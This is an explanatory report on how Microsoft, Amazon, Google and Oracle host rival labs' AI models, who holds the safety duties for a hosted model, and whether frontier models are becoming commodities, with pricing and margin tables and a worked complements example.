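# Cloud platforms that host rival AI models, the race for computing power, and responsibility for safety

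## What are these cloud platforms, and what does responsibility for a hosted model consist of?

Cloud computing companies rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. Since 2023 the largest of them have also sold access to artificial intelligence models, many of them built by other companies. The four that matter here are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. They are hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres at global scale. Each has a model-agnostic platform, a service that offers models from many developers through one account, one bill and one set of controls. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon can add an assistant that runs on an Anthropic model, and later switch to an OpenAI model, without opening an account with either developer.

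Labs are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop the most capable models. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest available at the time. A hosted model is one that customers access through a cloud whose operator did not develop it. Anthropic's Claude is therefore a hosted model on Amazon's cloud, while Google's Gemini on Google's own cloud is not.

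Several cloud executives say that models are becoming interchangeable. A company that believes this has less reason to build the best model and more reason to own the data centres and the customer relationships, and its choice affects how fast frontier AI develops. Hosting also divides work that one company can otherwise do alone. OpenAI built the model behind ChatGPT, runs it, holds the conversations and can close an account. When a bank offers Claude to its customers through Amazon, Anthropic built the model, Amazon runs it and the bank decides what customers use it for. Someone still has to test the model, watch for abuse and take responsibility for any harm.

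### The platforms and their catalogues

Amazon's platform is Amazon Bedrock, part of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft has Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, on its Azure cloud. Google Cloud has Model Garden, the catalogue within its Agent Platform. Oracle sells a comparable generative AI service, which in 2025 offered models from Cohere, Meta, xAI and Google. However, Oracle's larger role in AI is building data centres that labs rent.

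The catalogues are hard to compare by size. Microsoft advertises more than 11,000 models in Foundry, but in documentation from April 2026 it counted just over 1,900 and said that partners and community contributors supply the vast majority. Many of these are small or specialised, so the total is a poor guide to how many frontier models a customer can choose from. Google offers over 200 models, on top of what it calls the three leading closed-source language models, according to its release reproduced in JC's *Google Cloud expande a escolha e flexibilidade* (2026). Amazon's figure for Bedrock is the number of customers, with more than 300,000 active in October 2026 and spending on the service up more than tenfold during the year, according to Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI* (2026).

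A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model produces. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private, and open-weight if the developer publishes them, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model. Claude and OpenAI's frontier models are closed. Amazon's coding model Ergo, released in December 2026, is open-weight.

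Claude is available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, all listed in *Claude Platform on AWS*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation. OpenAI's models are on the same three clouds, and have been on Google's since October 2026. Foundry also carries models from Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, xAI and Cohere, alongside Microsoft's own. At Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised to add OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Meta's latest models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Focuses on Building Complete Enterprise AI Stack* (2026). Google claims to be the only hyperscaler with all three leading closed models, presumably Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Microsoft's list of suppliers does not include Google, which is consistent with the claim.

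Not every account can use every model in a platform's catalogue. OpenAI's cybersecurity models on Bedrock, for example, are available only to eligible customers through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026).

### How OpenAI's exclusivity ended

The overlap between the catalogues is recent. In July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the two companies dropped the exclusivity clause in January 2025, which let OpenAI rent computing power elsewhere. They did not change the terms for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Businesses that wanted to build on OpenAI's frontier models through a cloud still had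 to use Azure.

That ended on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that lets OpenAI serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that Microsoft will also stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* sets out the same terms in nearly the same words.

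Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need.

OpenAI's move to Amazon followed immediately, with the announcement for Bedrock on 28 April. Valora Analitik says the models became available there in June. By December, according to AWS, they had grown faster on Bedrock than any other supplier's models.

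Google took longer to offer OpenAI's models. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its frontier models and its coding agent, Codex, were coming to Google Cloud's Model Garden. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) reported that the deal expanded OpenAI's reach across clouds, and a Reuters report in Emirates 24|7, *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*, linked it to the end of Microsoft's exclusive distribution in April. Selected business customers first received a private preview of three models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI planned to open the offer to all customers within weeks (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden*, 2026). Google thus sells and bills for the models of a direct competitor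 to Gemini, and lets customers count the purchase towards their existing Google Cloud spending commitments.

### The path of one request

Suppose an insurance company has built an assistant that summarises claims using Claude through Bedrock. When an employee opens a claim and presses a button, the insurer's software creates a request containing the text of the claim, an instruction to summarise it and the name of the model. The software signs the request with credentials from the insurer's AWS account and sends it to a Bedrock address in a particular region.

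AWS checks that the signature is valid, that the account may use this model, and that the insurer has not exceeded its quota. On some platforms, the operator's software may also choose the model at this point. Microsoft offers a "model router" that does this, and in December 2026 Amazon was testing a gateway that estimates how hard a question is and sends easy ones to cheaper models.

The platform may also apply a safety filter. For language models that Microsoft hosts behind an API, Foundry filters hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence by default, but the customer can switch the filter off. The filter also doesn't run when the customer's software uses an API other than Microsoft's standard inference API, unless the customer adds filtering separately.

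The next step is inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. The system splits the claim into tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Specialised chips combine these with the model's weights to calculate a likely next token, add it to the text, and repeat until the summary is complete. The summary may pass through a filter before it returns to the insurer's software and appears on the employee's screen.

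The platform also counts tokens to bill the customer. Valora Analitik reports that Amazon charges US$1 per million input tokens and US$3 per million output tokens for Ergo. At those rates, summarizing a 2,000-token claim in 500 tokens would cost 0.35 cents.

At several points on this path, an operator could refuse the request, keep a copy or change the answer. Which company can do this depends on who runs the service.

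### Who runs the model

Three arrangements are common. In a cloud-run arrangement, the cloud operates the lab's model. In a lab-run arrangement, the lab operates its own service, usually on rented machines, and the cloud sells access to it. In a customer-run arrangement, the customer takes a model with open weights and operates it themselves. Anthropic sells Claude to AWS customers in both cloud-run and lab-run arrangements, and compares the two line by line in its documentation.

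| | Cloud-run: Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Lab-run: Claude Platform on AWS | Customer-run: an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the service | AWS | Anthropic | The customer |
| Where the working copy of the weights sits | On machines that AWS controls | On infrastructure that Anthropic manages | On the customer's own or rented machines |
| Who processes prompts and answers | AWS | Anthropic | The customer |
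| Who sets usage limits | AWS | Anthropic | The customer |
| Who sends the bill | AWS, for its own service | AWS, through its marketplace | The cloud, for machine time, if the customer rents |

The entry on weights for Bedrock is partly an inference. Anthropic writes that Bedrock runs entirely on infrastructure AWS controls, and running a model requires its weights, so that infrastructure must hold a working copy. Anthropic still owns the model, and having a copy on AWS's machines does not mean that AWS staff can open it.

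A cloud company can process a model's traffic without its staff reading it. In Bedrock, AWS's machines handle every prompt, but Amazon also offers a design it calls Zero Operator Access, which is meant to prevent its own staff from accessing the data during inference. According to AWS's *Claude Platform*, a product page from July 2026, AWS processes the data in Bedrock and does not share it with Anthropic or any third party. If that holds without exception, Anthropic, the company that knows Claude best, cannot see what Bedrock's customers do with it. Google also processes the requests for OpenAI's models on Google Cloud, which run on dedicated Google infrastructure behind an isolated gateway, according to Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026).

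If the insurer uses Claude Platform on AWS instead, AWS checks its identity and sends Anthropic a digital token confirming it. AWS handles identity and billing data, and Anthropic handles the rest of the request. The insurer has to set up an organisation with Anthropic and accept its commercial terms and usage policy. In return, it gets new Claude models on the day they launch, whereas Bedrock's customers wait for AWS's release schedule. AWS also distinguishes in its documentation between the service it operates and the one Anthropic operates.

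The phrase "on AWS" is a little misleading, because Anthropic says in *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* that it processes customers' data outside the AWS boundary. Its documentation adds that inference may move to Anthropic's primary cloud. Customers can restrict inference to a chosen geography. If Digital Matters, a minor site, is right in *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026), Google Cloud gained a similar offering in October 2026, with Anthropic running Claude and Google billing customers.

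Customers who run models themselves depend on the cloud provider to different degrees. Under Microsoft's "managed compute" option, the weights sit on virtual machines dedicated to one customer, who pays for machine hours instead of tokens and has to connect any safety filter separately. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced in November that this option was open to all customers and that Microsoft was testing a way to deploy open-weight models on customers' own clusters. A company can also download Ergo and run it on its own servers, in which case its prompts need not reach any cloud and Amazon cannot turn the model off.

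A model can be cloud-run even when the machines are in the customer's own building. For example, Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2 December 2026) that customers could have Claude inside their own data centres. The customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Prompts and answers stay inside the customer's security perimeter, and Anthropic has no access to them. Amazon says it meets security requirements that Anthropic set.

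A customer's contract is not always with the company that runs the platform. Microsoft's documentation of April 2026 describes Microsoft as the data processor for models that it hosts behind an API. For Claude in Foundry, however, it refers customers to Anthropic's data-processing terms, although Microsoft provides the support. A customer who wants to know who handles its prompts has to look up the particular model.

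### The six safety duties

What a company has to do about the safety of a hosted model comes to six duties, and the arrangements above divide them differently.

*Testing before release* means finding out what a model can do, and what it refuses to do, before customers get it. Testers might ask a new model for step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus, and delay its release until it stops giving any. Different companies can be responsible for testing models in the same catalogue. Microsoft says it has evaluated the models it sells directly, while the suppliers of partner and community models typically validate their own.

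*Filtering during use* means checking individual prompts and answers and blocking the harmful ones. Foundry's default filter does this when it stops an answer that encourages self-harm.

*Detecting misuse* can require examining many requests together. An account might ask for forty short pieces of code, each harmless on its own, that together make a program for locking a hospital's files. A filter that checks one request at a time would pass all forty. Looking across requests normally requires a record of them, but many business customers ask for zero data retention, under which the operator does not store prompts and outputs after answering the request. Anthropic offers this on Claude Platform on AWS, and Google plans to add it for OpenAI's models.

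*Cutting off access* means stopping a user, an application or a whole model once something has gone wrong. A cloud provider can suspend an account, and customers sometimes build their own switch. Delta Air Lines built one that blocks traffic to an AI agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to its chief architect in MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

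*Reporting incidents* means telling the people affected, the authorities and the other companies in the chain. If an agent running on a hosted model deletes a clinic's patient records, the clinic needs to know, and so does the lab, because other customers' agents may have the same fault.

*Paying for harm* means compensating whoever suffered the loss. If the insurer's assistant leaves a crucial injury out of its summary and the insurer wrongly rejects the claim, the claimant loses money, and a contract or a court must determine whether the insurer, the cloud provider or the lab pays.

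When the insurer uses Claude in Bedrock, Anthropic tests the model before release and the insurer decides which filters its assistant uses. AWS has the traffic and is best placed to notice abuse, and either AWS or the insurer can shut the assistant down. Contracts and local law determine who must report an incident and who pays. If the insurer moves to Claude Platform on AWS, detection shifts to Anthropic, which now has the traffic and can refuse to serve it. If the insurer downloads an open-weight model to its own servers, the developer may have tested the model, but the insurer is responsible for filtering, detection and cut-off. The question "Who is responsible?" therefore has up to six answers for a single model. Some of those answers change when the insurer moves from Bedrock to Claude Platform, even though the model is the same and AWS still sends the bill.

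## Are AI models becoming commodities, as cloud executives say?

Commoditization happens when buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable and the price falls towards the cost of supply. Most drivers, for example, don't care which refinery made their petrol, so a station that charges noticeably more than the one across the road loses business. If AI models are becoming commodities, labs will struggle to earn back what they spend on training, and more of the profit will go to the companies that own data centres and customer accounts.

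### What the executives have said

Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in a March 2025 podcast that "the models are getting commoditized". According to The Decoder, he also called OpenAI a product company "that happens to have fantastic models" and said that models alone were not enough, so companies would have to compete on products and on the full stack of systems beneath them.

On 14 June 2026 Nadella published an essay about a different worry. Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, quotes him warning of a world in which every sector loses value to "a few models that eat everything they see". If that happened, Nadella wrote, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it".

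The two statements cannot both describe the same market. When products are interchangeable, sellers undercut one another and none can earn much more than its costs. Nadella's warning makes most sense if commoditization was moving more slowly than he had hoped, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"*.

The essay also advises companies on how to make models interchangeable. Nadella wanted them to build their own tests, data and training systems, so that they could replace the underlying "generalist" model and keep the expertise they had built on top. He repeated the advice on Microsoft's earnings call of 29 July. Silicon Canals reports that he told companies to separate the model from the harness, the software that holds its memory, context and the actions it may take, so that they could swap one model for another. In November he warned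 that one company's monopoly over AI could endanger the economy and democracy, according to RBC-Ukraine's *CEO Microsoft*, which cites The Verge.

Microsoft's own models have lagged behind the leaders, and the company sells the software that customers would keep when they change models. Waters (2026) notes in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model* that this software can also become a choke point.

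On an earnings call on 29 October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that six to eight models could become capable of handling at least 95 per cent of workloads over the next two to three years. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "most customers are going to use multiple models". Earlier that month Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's relations with its sales partners, said that "there isn't one model to rule them all", as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*.

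Amazon earns money from Bedrock whichever model a customer picks. It also owns roughly 9 per cent of Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg calculation reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, and has announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Very cheap models would therefore reduce the value of some of its holdings.

### Using several models is a different claim

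Jassy and Borno mostly say that customers will use several models, which doesn't mean the models are interchangeable. Customers may use several because the models differ, just as a household pays for both Netflix and Disney+ because they show different films. Borno explained that some customers want speed and others low cost, and that coding calls for a different model from business analysis. Jassy expected different models to stand out in reasoning, coding, visual tasks, latency and cost.

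Jassy's 95 per cent could support either claim, because Millward's account of the call doesn't make clear whether each of the six to eight models can handle 95 per cent of workloads or they cover that 95 per cent between them. In the first case, a customer can pick any of the models for nearly everything, while in the second, each may be the only good choice for its own share.

The clearest statement that models are interchangeable comes from Justin Copie, chief executive of Innovative Solutions, an Amazon partner that makes money by moving customers' AI work to AWS. He told Haranas that models had mostly become "smart enough" for the choice to be a business decision, and that it mattered little which one was smarter.

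### Three tests of a commodity

A product is a commodity when it meets three conditions. Buyers regard rival versions as interchangeable, so a small difference in price leads many of them to switch. Switching takes little time or money and carries little risk. The price is close to the cost of supply.

Competition between identical models pushes their price down toward what a lab spends on answering each request. Suppose two labs have each spent $1 billion training identical models, and each request costs one cent to serve. If one lab charges three cents, the other can take its customers by charging 2.9. The first lab then earns more by cutting its price to 2.8 cents than by losing those customers, and the price keeps falling until it is just above one cent. Neither lab recovers its $1 billion, because that money is already spent and each lab still gains from any customer who pays more than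 one cent.

Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, writes in *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) that if models are undifferentiated, prices will fall to the marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If customers have different preferences, labs can charge more.

Products can be interchangeable even when customers don't readily switch between suppliers. Electricity is the same whichever company bills for it, but many households stay with an expensive supplier because changing is a nuisance.

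### Do buyers treat models as interchangeable?

The leading models have drawn close together on at least one broad measure. On Arena, a leaderboard where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March 2026, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Jarry (2026) cites in *As AI Gets Cheaper, the Real Business Opportunity Is Shifting*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 25-point lead would be expected to win about 54 per cent of votes (1/(1 + 10^(−25/400))). Few users would notice that difference in daily work. But votes on single answers are a poor guide to whether a model can finish a coding task that takes hours.

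Fradkin points out that labs release more capable models many times a year and that no provider can expect to always have the best one.

Open-weight models lag behind the leading models, but the size of the gap is disputed. Stanford said the gap between the leading American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", and several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI*, a report for investors, attributes their performance to efficient algorithms and to distillation, training one model on another's outputs. If that is right, some lag will remain, because developers cannot distil a model until they have access to its outputs. The lag could still be short enough that many buyers don't mind it.

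Prices give some idea of what buyers think the gap is worth. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists prices from 19 June 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. The last column gives the cost, at these prices, of the insurer's job from the previous section, summarising a 2,000-token claim in 500 tokens.

| Model | Tier | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Cost of one summary |
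|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Frontier | 5.00 | 30.00 | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Frontier | 5.00 | 25.00 | 2.25 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Frontier | 2.00 | 12.00 | 1.0 cent |
| GPT-5.1 | Mid | 1.25 | 10.00 | 0.75 cents |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Mid | 1.20 | 4.10 | 0.45 cents |
| Mistral Large | Mid | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.18 cents |

A summary from Claude Opus 4.8 costs about five times as much as one from GLM-5.2. If buyers considered the two models interchangeable, Anthropic could not charge that much for long. The real price gap may be smaller, because labs count tokens differently and a better model may need fewer attempts. Even so, price differences this large are hard to explain if AI models are commodities.

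#### What happens when a new model appears

Fradkin tested more directly whether models are interchangeable by looking at how customers responded when a new one came out. He collected daily OpenRouter usage figures for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025, and studied the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If models are close substitutes, use of rival models should drop when a new one is released.

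New models mostly did not take users from existing ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook every model Fradkin had chosen for comparison, yet use of those models did not fall when it was released. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also rose quickly, though it stayed below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and use of its rivals showed no obvious change. Google was offering Gemini 2.5 Pro in a free version with tight usage limits, so this last result is weaker evidence of how customers would respond to a paid one.

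He also found that customers kept paying more for a model with a lower score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Claude scored 60.4 per cent on the coding benchmark Aider without its extended reasoning mode, and Gemini scored 72.9 per cent. Claude was still the most used model in both coding apps he examined, Cline and Roo Code, followed by Gemini.

Fradkin calls this horizontal differentiation, where some people prefer one product and some another at the same price, as opposed to vertical differentiation, where everyone agrees which product is better. Horizontal differentiation protects a lab that has lost the lead, because some customers still prefer its model. He is less sure why developers prefer Claude. It may be better at coding in ways that the benchmark doesn't measure, or developers may have built their tools around it.

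The study has clear limits. OpenRouter was small, with customers spending a little over $200,000 a day by April 2025, and much of its traffic came from programming and role-playing apps. Other events could have changed usage in the same weeks, and the models are now several generations old. But Fradkin found little commodity behaviour even on OpenRouter, where it should be easiest to find because customers can change models with very little work.

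#### How much price matters

A larger study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), covers 100 trillion tokens. Across the models on the marketplace, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. In a commodity market such as wheat, a seller who charged 10 per cent less than the others would sell everything he had.

That figure should be read with caution because it compares different models. Expensive models tend to be better, and their quality attracts use that their price would otherwise discourage. Fradkin notes that measuring how customers respond to price requires observing how use changes when a single model's price changes.

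OpenAI cut the price of Luna, one of its cheaper models, by more than 80 per cent to win market share, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz in *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026). A lab makes such a cut only if it expects buyers to care a good deal about price. Tunguz also reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53 per cent in August to the mid-40s by early October. He concludes that models may just have become commodities. His figures also fit a narrower conclusion, that cheap models compete hard with one another and are taking over work that never needed a frontier model.

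Models can also differ in what they refuse to do. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, it first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety controls blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face's staff instead used GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, Silicon Canals reports. Nadella cited the case as a reason to have several models available, and it is a good reason because the models were not interchangeable.

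### How cheap is it to switch?

Switching models can be as simple as changing the model's name in a request, which is roughly what it takes on OpenRouter. Morningstar lists nearly frictionless switching on third-party platforms among investors' main worries about the AI labs. Microsoft reported in July that the number of customers building with models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since the start of 2026.

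Contracts do little to keep customers from leaving. Anthropic published a prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 26 October 2026, with unusually detailed figures. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the second quarter alone.

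Anthropic also got 48 per cent of its revenue through cloud platforms in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, Hindustan Times reports. These platforms sell rival models too, so customers can try another lab's model without opening a new account.

Microsoft and Meta cut their internal use of Claude over the past year in favour of their own systems, to save money, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud*. Anthropic is exposed to such decisions because its five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports. On revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, that is an average of more than $1.6 billion each, and a company spending that much can afford to build a replacement.

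A business that depends on a model's answers has to do more than change the model's name in the request. If the insurer replaces Claude, it has to run old claims through the new model, check that the summaries still include every injury, and rewrite instructions that the new model responds to differently. Replacing the model in an agent that uses tools and keeps a memory takes more work, so Nadella advises companies to keep the model separate from the harness. Companies that have not done so may find switching expensive.

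The labs are also making it harder for customers to switch by selling them both applications and developer platforms. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of Anthropic's customers with annual revenue of at least $100,000 used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30 per cent in late 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. To switch, an insurer whose staff use Claude's apps every day would have to retrain them as well as change its software.

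#### What retention shows

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September 2026, which looks like strong evidence that customers stay. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending roughly $900, even after accounting for those who cut back or left.

But the figure reflects both how many customers stayed and how much more they spent. If half of those customers had left and the rest had increased their spending eighteenfold, the result would still be 900 per cent. Use was also growing enormously across the industry. Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Even a supplier of an ordinary product could have reported excellent retention in such a market. Anthropic clearly didn't lose customers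 who accounted for a large share of its revenue, but the figure doesn't show whether customers found it hard to leave or had no wish to.

### How close is the price to the cost?

Prices have been falling quickly. Morningstar writes that the price of a fixed level of capability has collapsed since 2023, and Tunguz writes that model prices recently fell by 41 per cent while token use rose by half. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its new Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25 per cent less for typical workloads than Fable 5.

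None of this shows that price is near cost, because costs have been falling too. Computers became cheaper for decades while some of their makers earned large profits. Anthropic attributes its September cuts to lower prices and greater efficiency, and says it made them "while preserving our margins", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

The margins themselves are large. Tom's Hardware calculated them from the prospectus:

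| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |
| Share left after partner fees and marketing as well | 2% | 66% |

In early 2025 Anthropic took in about $1.14 for each dollar it spent serving customers, which is close to what one would expect of a commodity. A year later it took in about $6.80, a margin of about 85 per cent. Competition had not forced the price down to the cost of answering requests, and the gap was widening. Partner fees, which include what the clouds keep for selling Claude, account for much of the difference between 85 and 66 per cent.

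Revenue grew at the same time, from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Rapid growth together with a rising margin is harder to explain if customers regard the product as interchangeable. Growth alone would prove little, because a seller of commodities can also grow quickly when demand surges.

A shortage of computing power is one possible explanation. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". During a shortage, even a commodity such as oil sells for far more than it costs to produce. Some of the 85 per cent may therefore disappear once the industry has built enough data centres. But the shortage alone doesn't explain why buyers pay five times as much for Opus as for GLM-5.2, since both need chips to run.

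Later figures show more pressure. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed to 47 per cent from about 144 per cent in the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had a noticeable but limited effect, taking about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, or a little over 3 per cent of what it would otherwise have been.

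The company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable donations, fell from 19 to 15 per cent, mainly because it bought expensive computing power at short notice. Sacra, a research firm, calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times total spending on computing and infrastructure. It warns against reading this ratio as a gross margin, because the spending covers research as well as serving customers.

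Anthropic earns a great deal on each request but spends most of it on developing its next models, so its overall profit is small or negative. It made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Morningstar writes that Anthropic made an operating profit in both quarters, but it may be using an adjusted measure, because the second quarter's profit of $974 million implies a loss of nearly $1.7 billion in the first. Anthropic lost $567 million in the third quarter, after $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations.

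All of these figures come from one lab, which sells mainly to businesses. By October, OpenAI had filed for a share sale only confidentially, so there was no comparable public account of its costs. A lab with more free users or cheaper models could have much lower margins.

### Which parts of the market pass

The closest thing to a commodity is a single open-weight model sold by several hosts. Companies such as Groq, Lambda and DeepInfra can run the same published weights, and OpenRouter can send each request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest. Because the product is the same and switching is automatic, a host can charge little more than its costs.

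Many models are now good enough for routine, high-volume work, such as pulling dates out of invoices or sorting emails by subject. *State of AI* finds that open models dominate this cheap work, while closed models handle higher-stakes tasks. In a September 2026 survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research, open-weight models handled more than a third of the companies' tokens, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, Bloomberg Opinion reports. The companies expected that share to reach 41 per cent within another year.

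Models used for the most demanding work do not meet the three tests for a commodity. Customers pay a premium for the newest models, and Anthropic charges far more than it spends on serving them. The switching test is the least certain of the three, because ease of switching depends on how a customer has built its software. Switching is harder in the labs' own applications, such as ChatGPT and the Claude apps, because the customer has to replace a whole product.

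| Part of the market | Interchangeable? | Cheap to switch? | Price near the cost of serving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open-weight model from different hosts | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Routine work at high volume | Mostly | Usually | Getting closer |
| Demanding work, such as complex coding | No | Depends on the customer's software | No, judging by Anthropic |
| The labs' own applications | No | Less so | Unclear |

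Open-weight models' share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens. If they cost one-fifth as much per token as other models, a third of the tokens would account for about 9 per cent of spending. Jassy's forecast about workloads could likewise be right while the labs with the best models keep most of the revenue. If 95 per cent of workloads became routine, and each of the remaining 5 per cent cost twenty times as much as a routine one, that 5 per cent would still account for just over half of all spending.

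Work also moves from the expensive part of the market to the cheap part as models age. By June 2026, GPT-5.1 already counted as a mid-tier model on OpenRouter, with output priced at a third of GPT-5.5's. Nadella's March 2025 statement is largely true of any given level of capability, which gets cheaper and easier to find elsewhere. His June 2026 fear concerns the newest models, for which customers still pay a premium. A lab can charge that premium only while it keeps releasing models that its rivals have not matched.

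## Why would a cloud provider want AI models to be cheap?

A cloud provider has a reason to want cheap AI models, even if it builds none itself, because its customers pay for both the model and the computing that runs it. The bill may show a single price per token, but the lab and the cloud provider each take a share. If the lab charges less, customers can afford to use the model more, and the cloud provider has room to charge more.

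### Commoditizing a complement

Two products are complements when people buy them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. For instance, when flights to Miami get cheaper, Miami's hotels fill up and can raise their rates. Joel Spolsky (2002) drew a business rule from this in *Strategy Letter V*: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A cheaper complement lets a company sell more of its own product and charge more for it.

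His main example is the personal computer. IBM built its PC from off-the-shelf parts and published the details of how they connected, because it wanted many companies to make cheap memory, printers and other add-ins. Other manufacturers used the same documentation to clone the whole machine. Microsoft had licensed its operating system to IBM non-exclusively, so it could also sell it, as MS-DOS, to Compaq and hundreds of other PC makers. The PC makers undercut one another until they earned very little on each machine, but every PC still needed an operating system, and Microsoft didn't cut its price.

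The strategy also protects the cloud provider. Gwern's *Laws of Tech* describes companies that dominate one layer of an industry and encourage so much competition in the neighbouring layers that no strong rival can emerge there. A cloud provider that depends on one lab for its best model is like the PC makers, with a single supplier that can raise its price. It is much safer with three or four such labs in its catalogue.

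But Spolsky thought hardware companies would find it much harder to turn software into a commodity than the reverse. A little extra code lets one program run on many machines, so software can easily commoditise hardware, whereas programs differ in small ways that users care about. He would not change browsers because he was used to one keyboard shortcut. Data centres are hardware and models are software, which suggests that cloud providers have the harder job. Buyers still pay a premium for frontier models, which is consistent with this.

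### A worked example

The economics goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 considered two companies, one selling copper and the other zinc, to customers who combine them into brass. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) explains that when one seller raises its price, the other loses sales too, and an independent seller ignores the other's loss. Each would therefore like the other to charge less.

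Suppose that customers buy Q units of AI service, where

Q = 10 − m − r

Here m is the lab's fee per unit and r is the cloud provider's charge per unit. Each unit costs the cloud provider 2 to supply, so its profit is (r − 2)(10 − m − r). Profit is zero if the provider charges 2, which only covers its cost, or 10 − m, when nobody buys. Profit is highest halfway between the two, at r = (12 − m)/2.

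If the lab's fee is 4 per unit, the cloud provider adds its own charge of 4, sells 2 units and makes a profit of 4. If the fee falls to 1, the provider raises its charge to 5.5, sells 3.5 units and makes a profit of 12.25. Customers also gain, because the total price falls from 8 to 6.5 per unit. The lab's revenue falls from 8 to 3.5.

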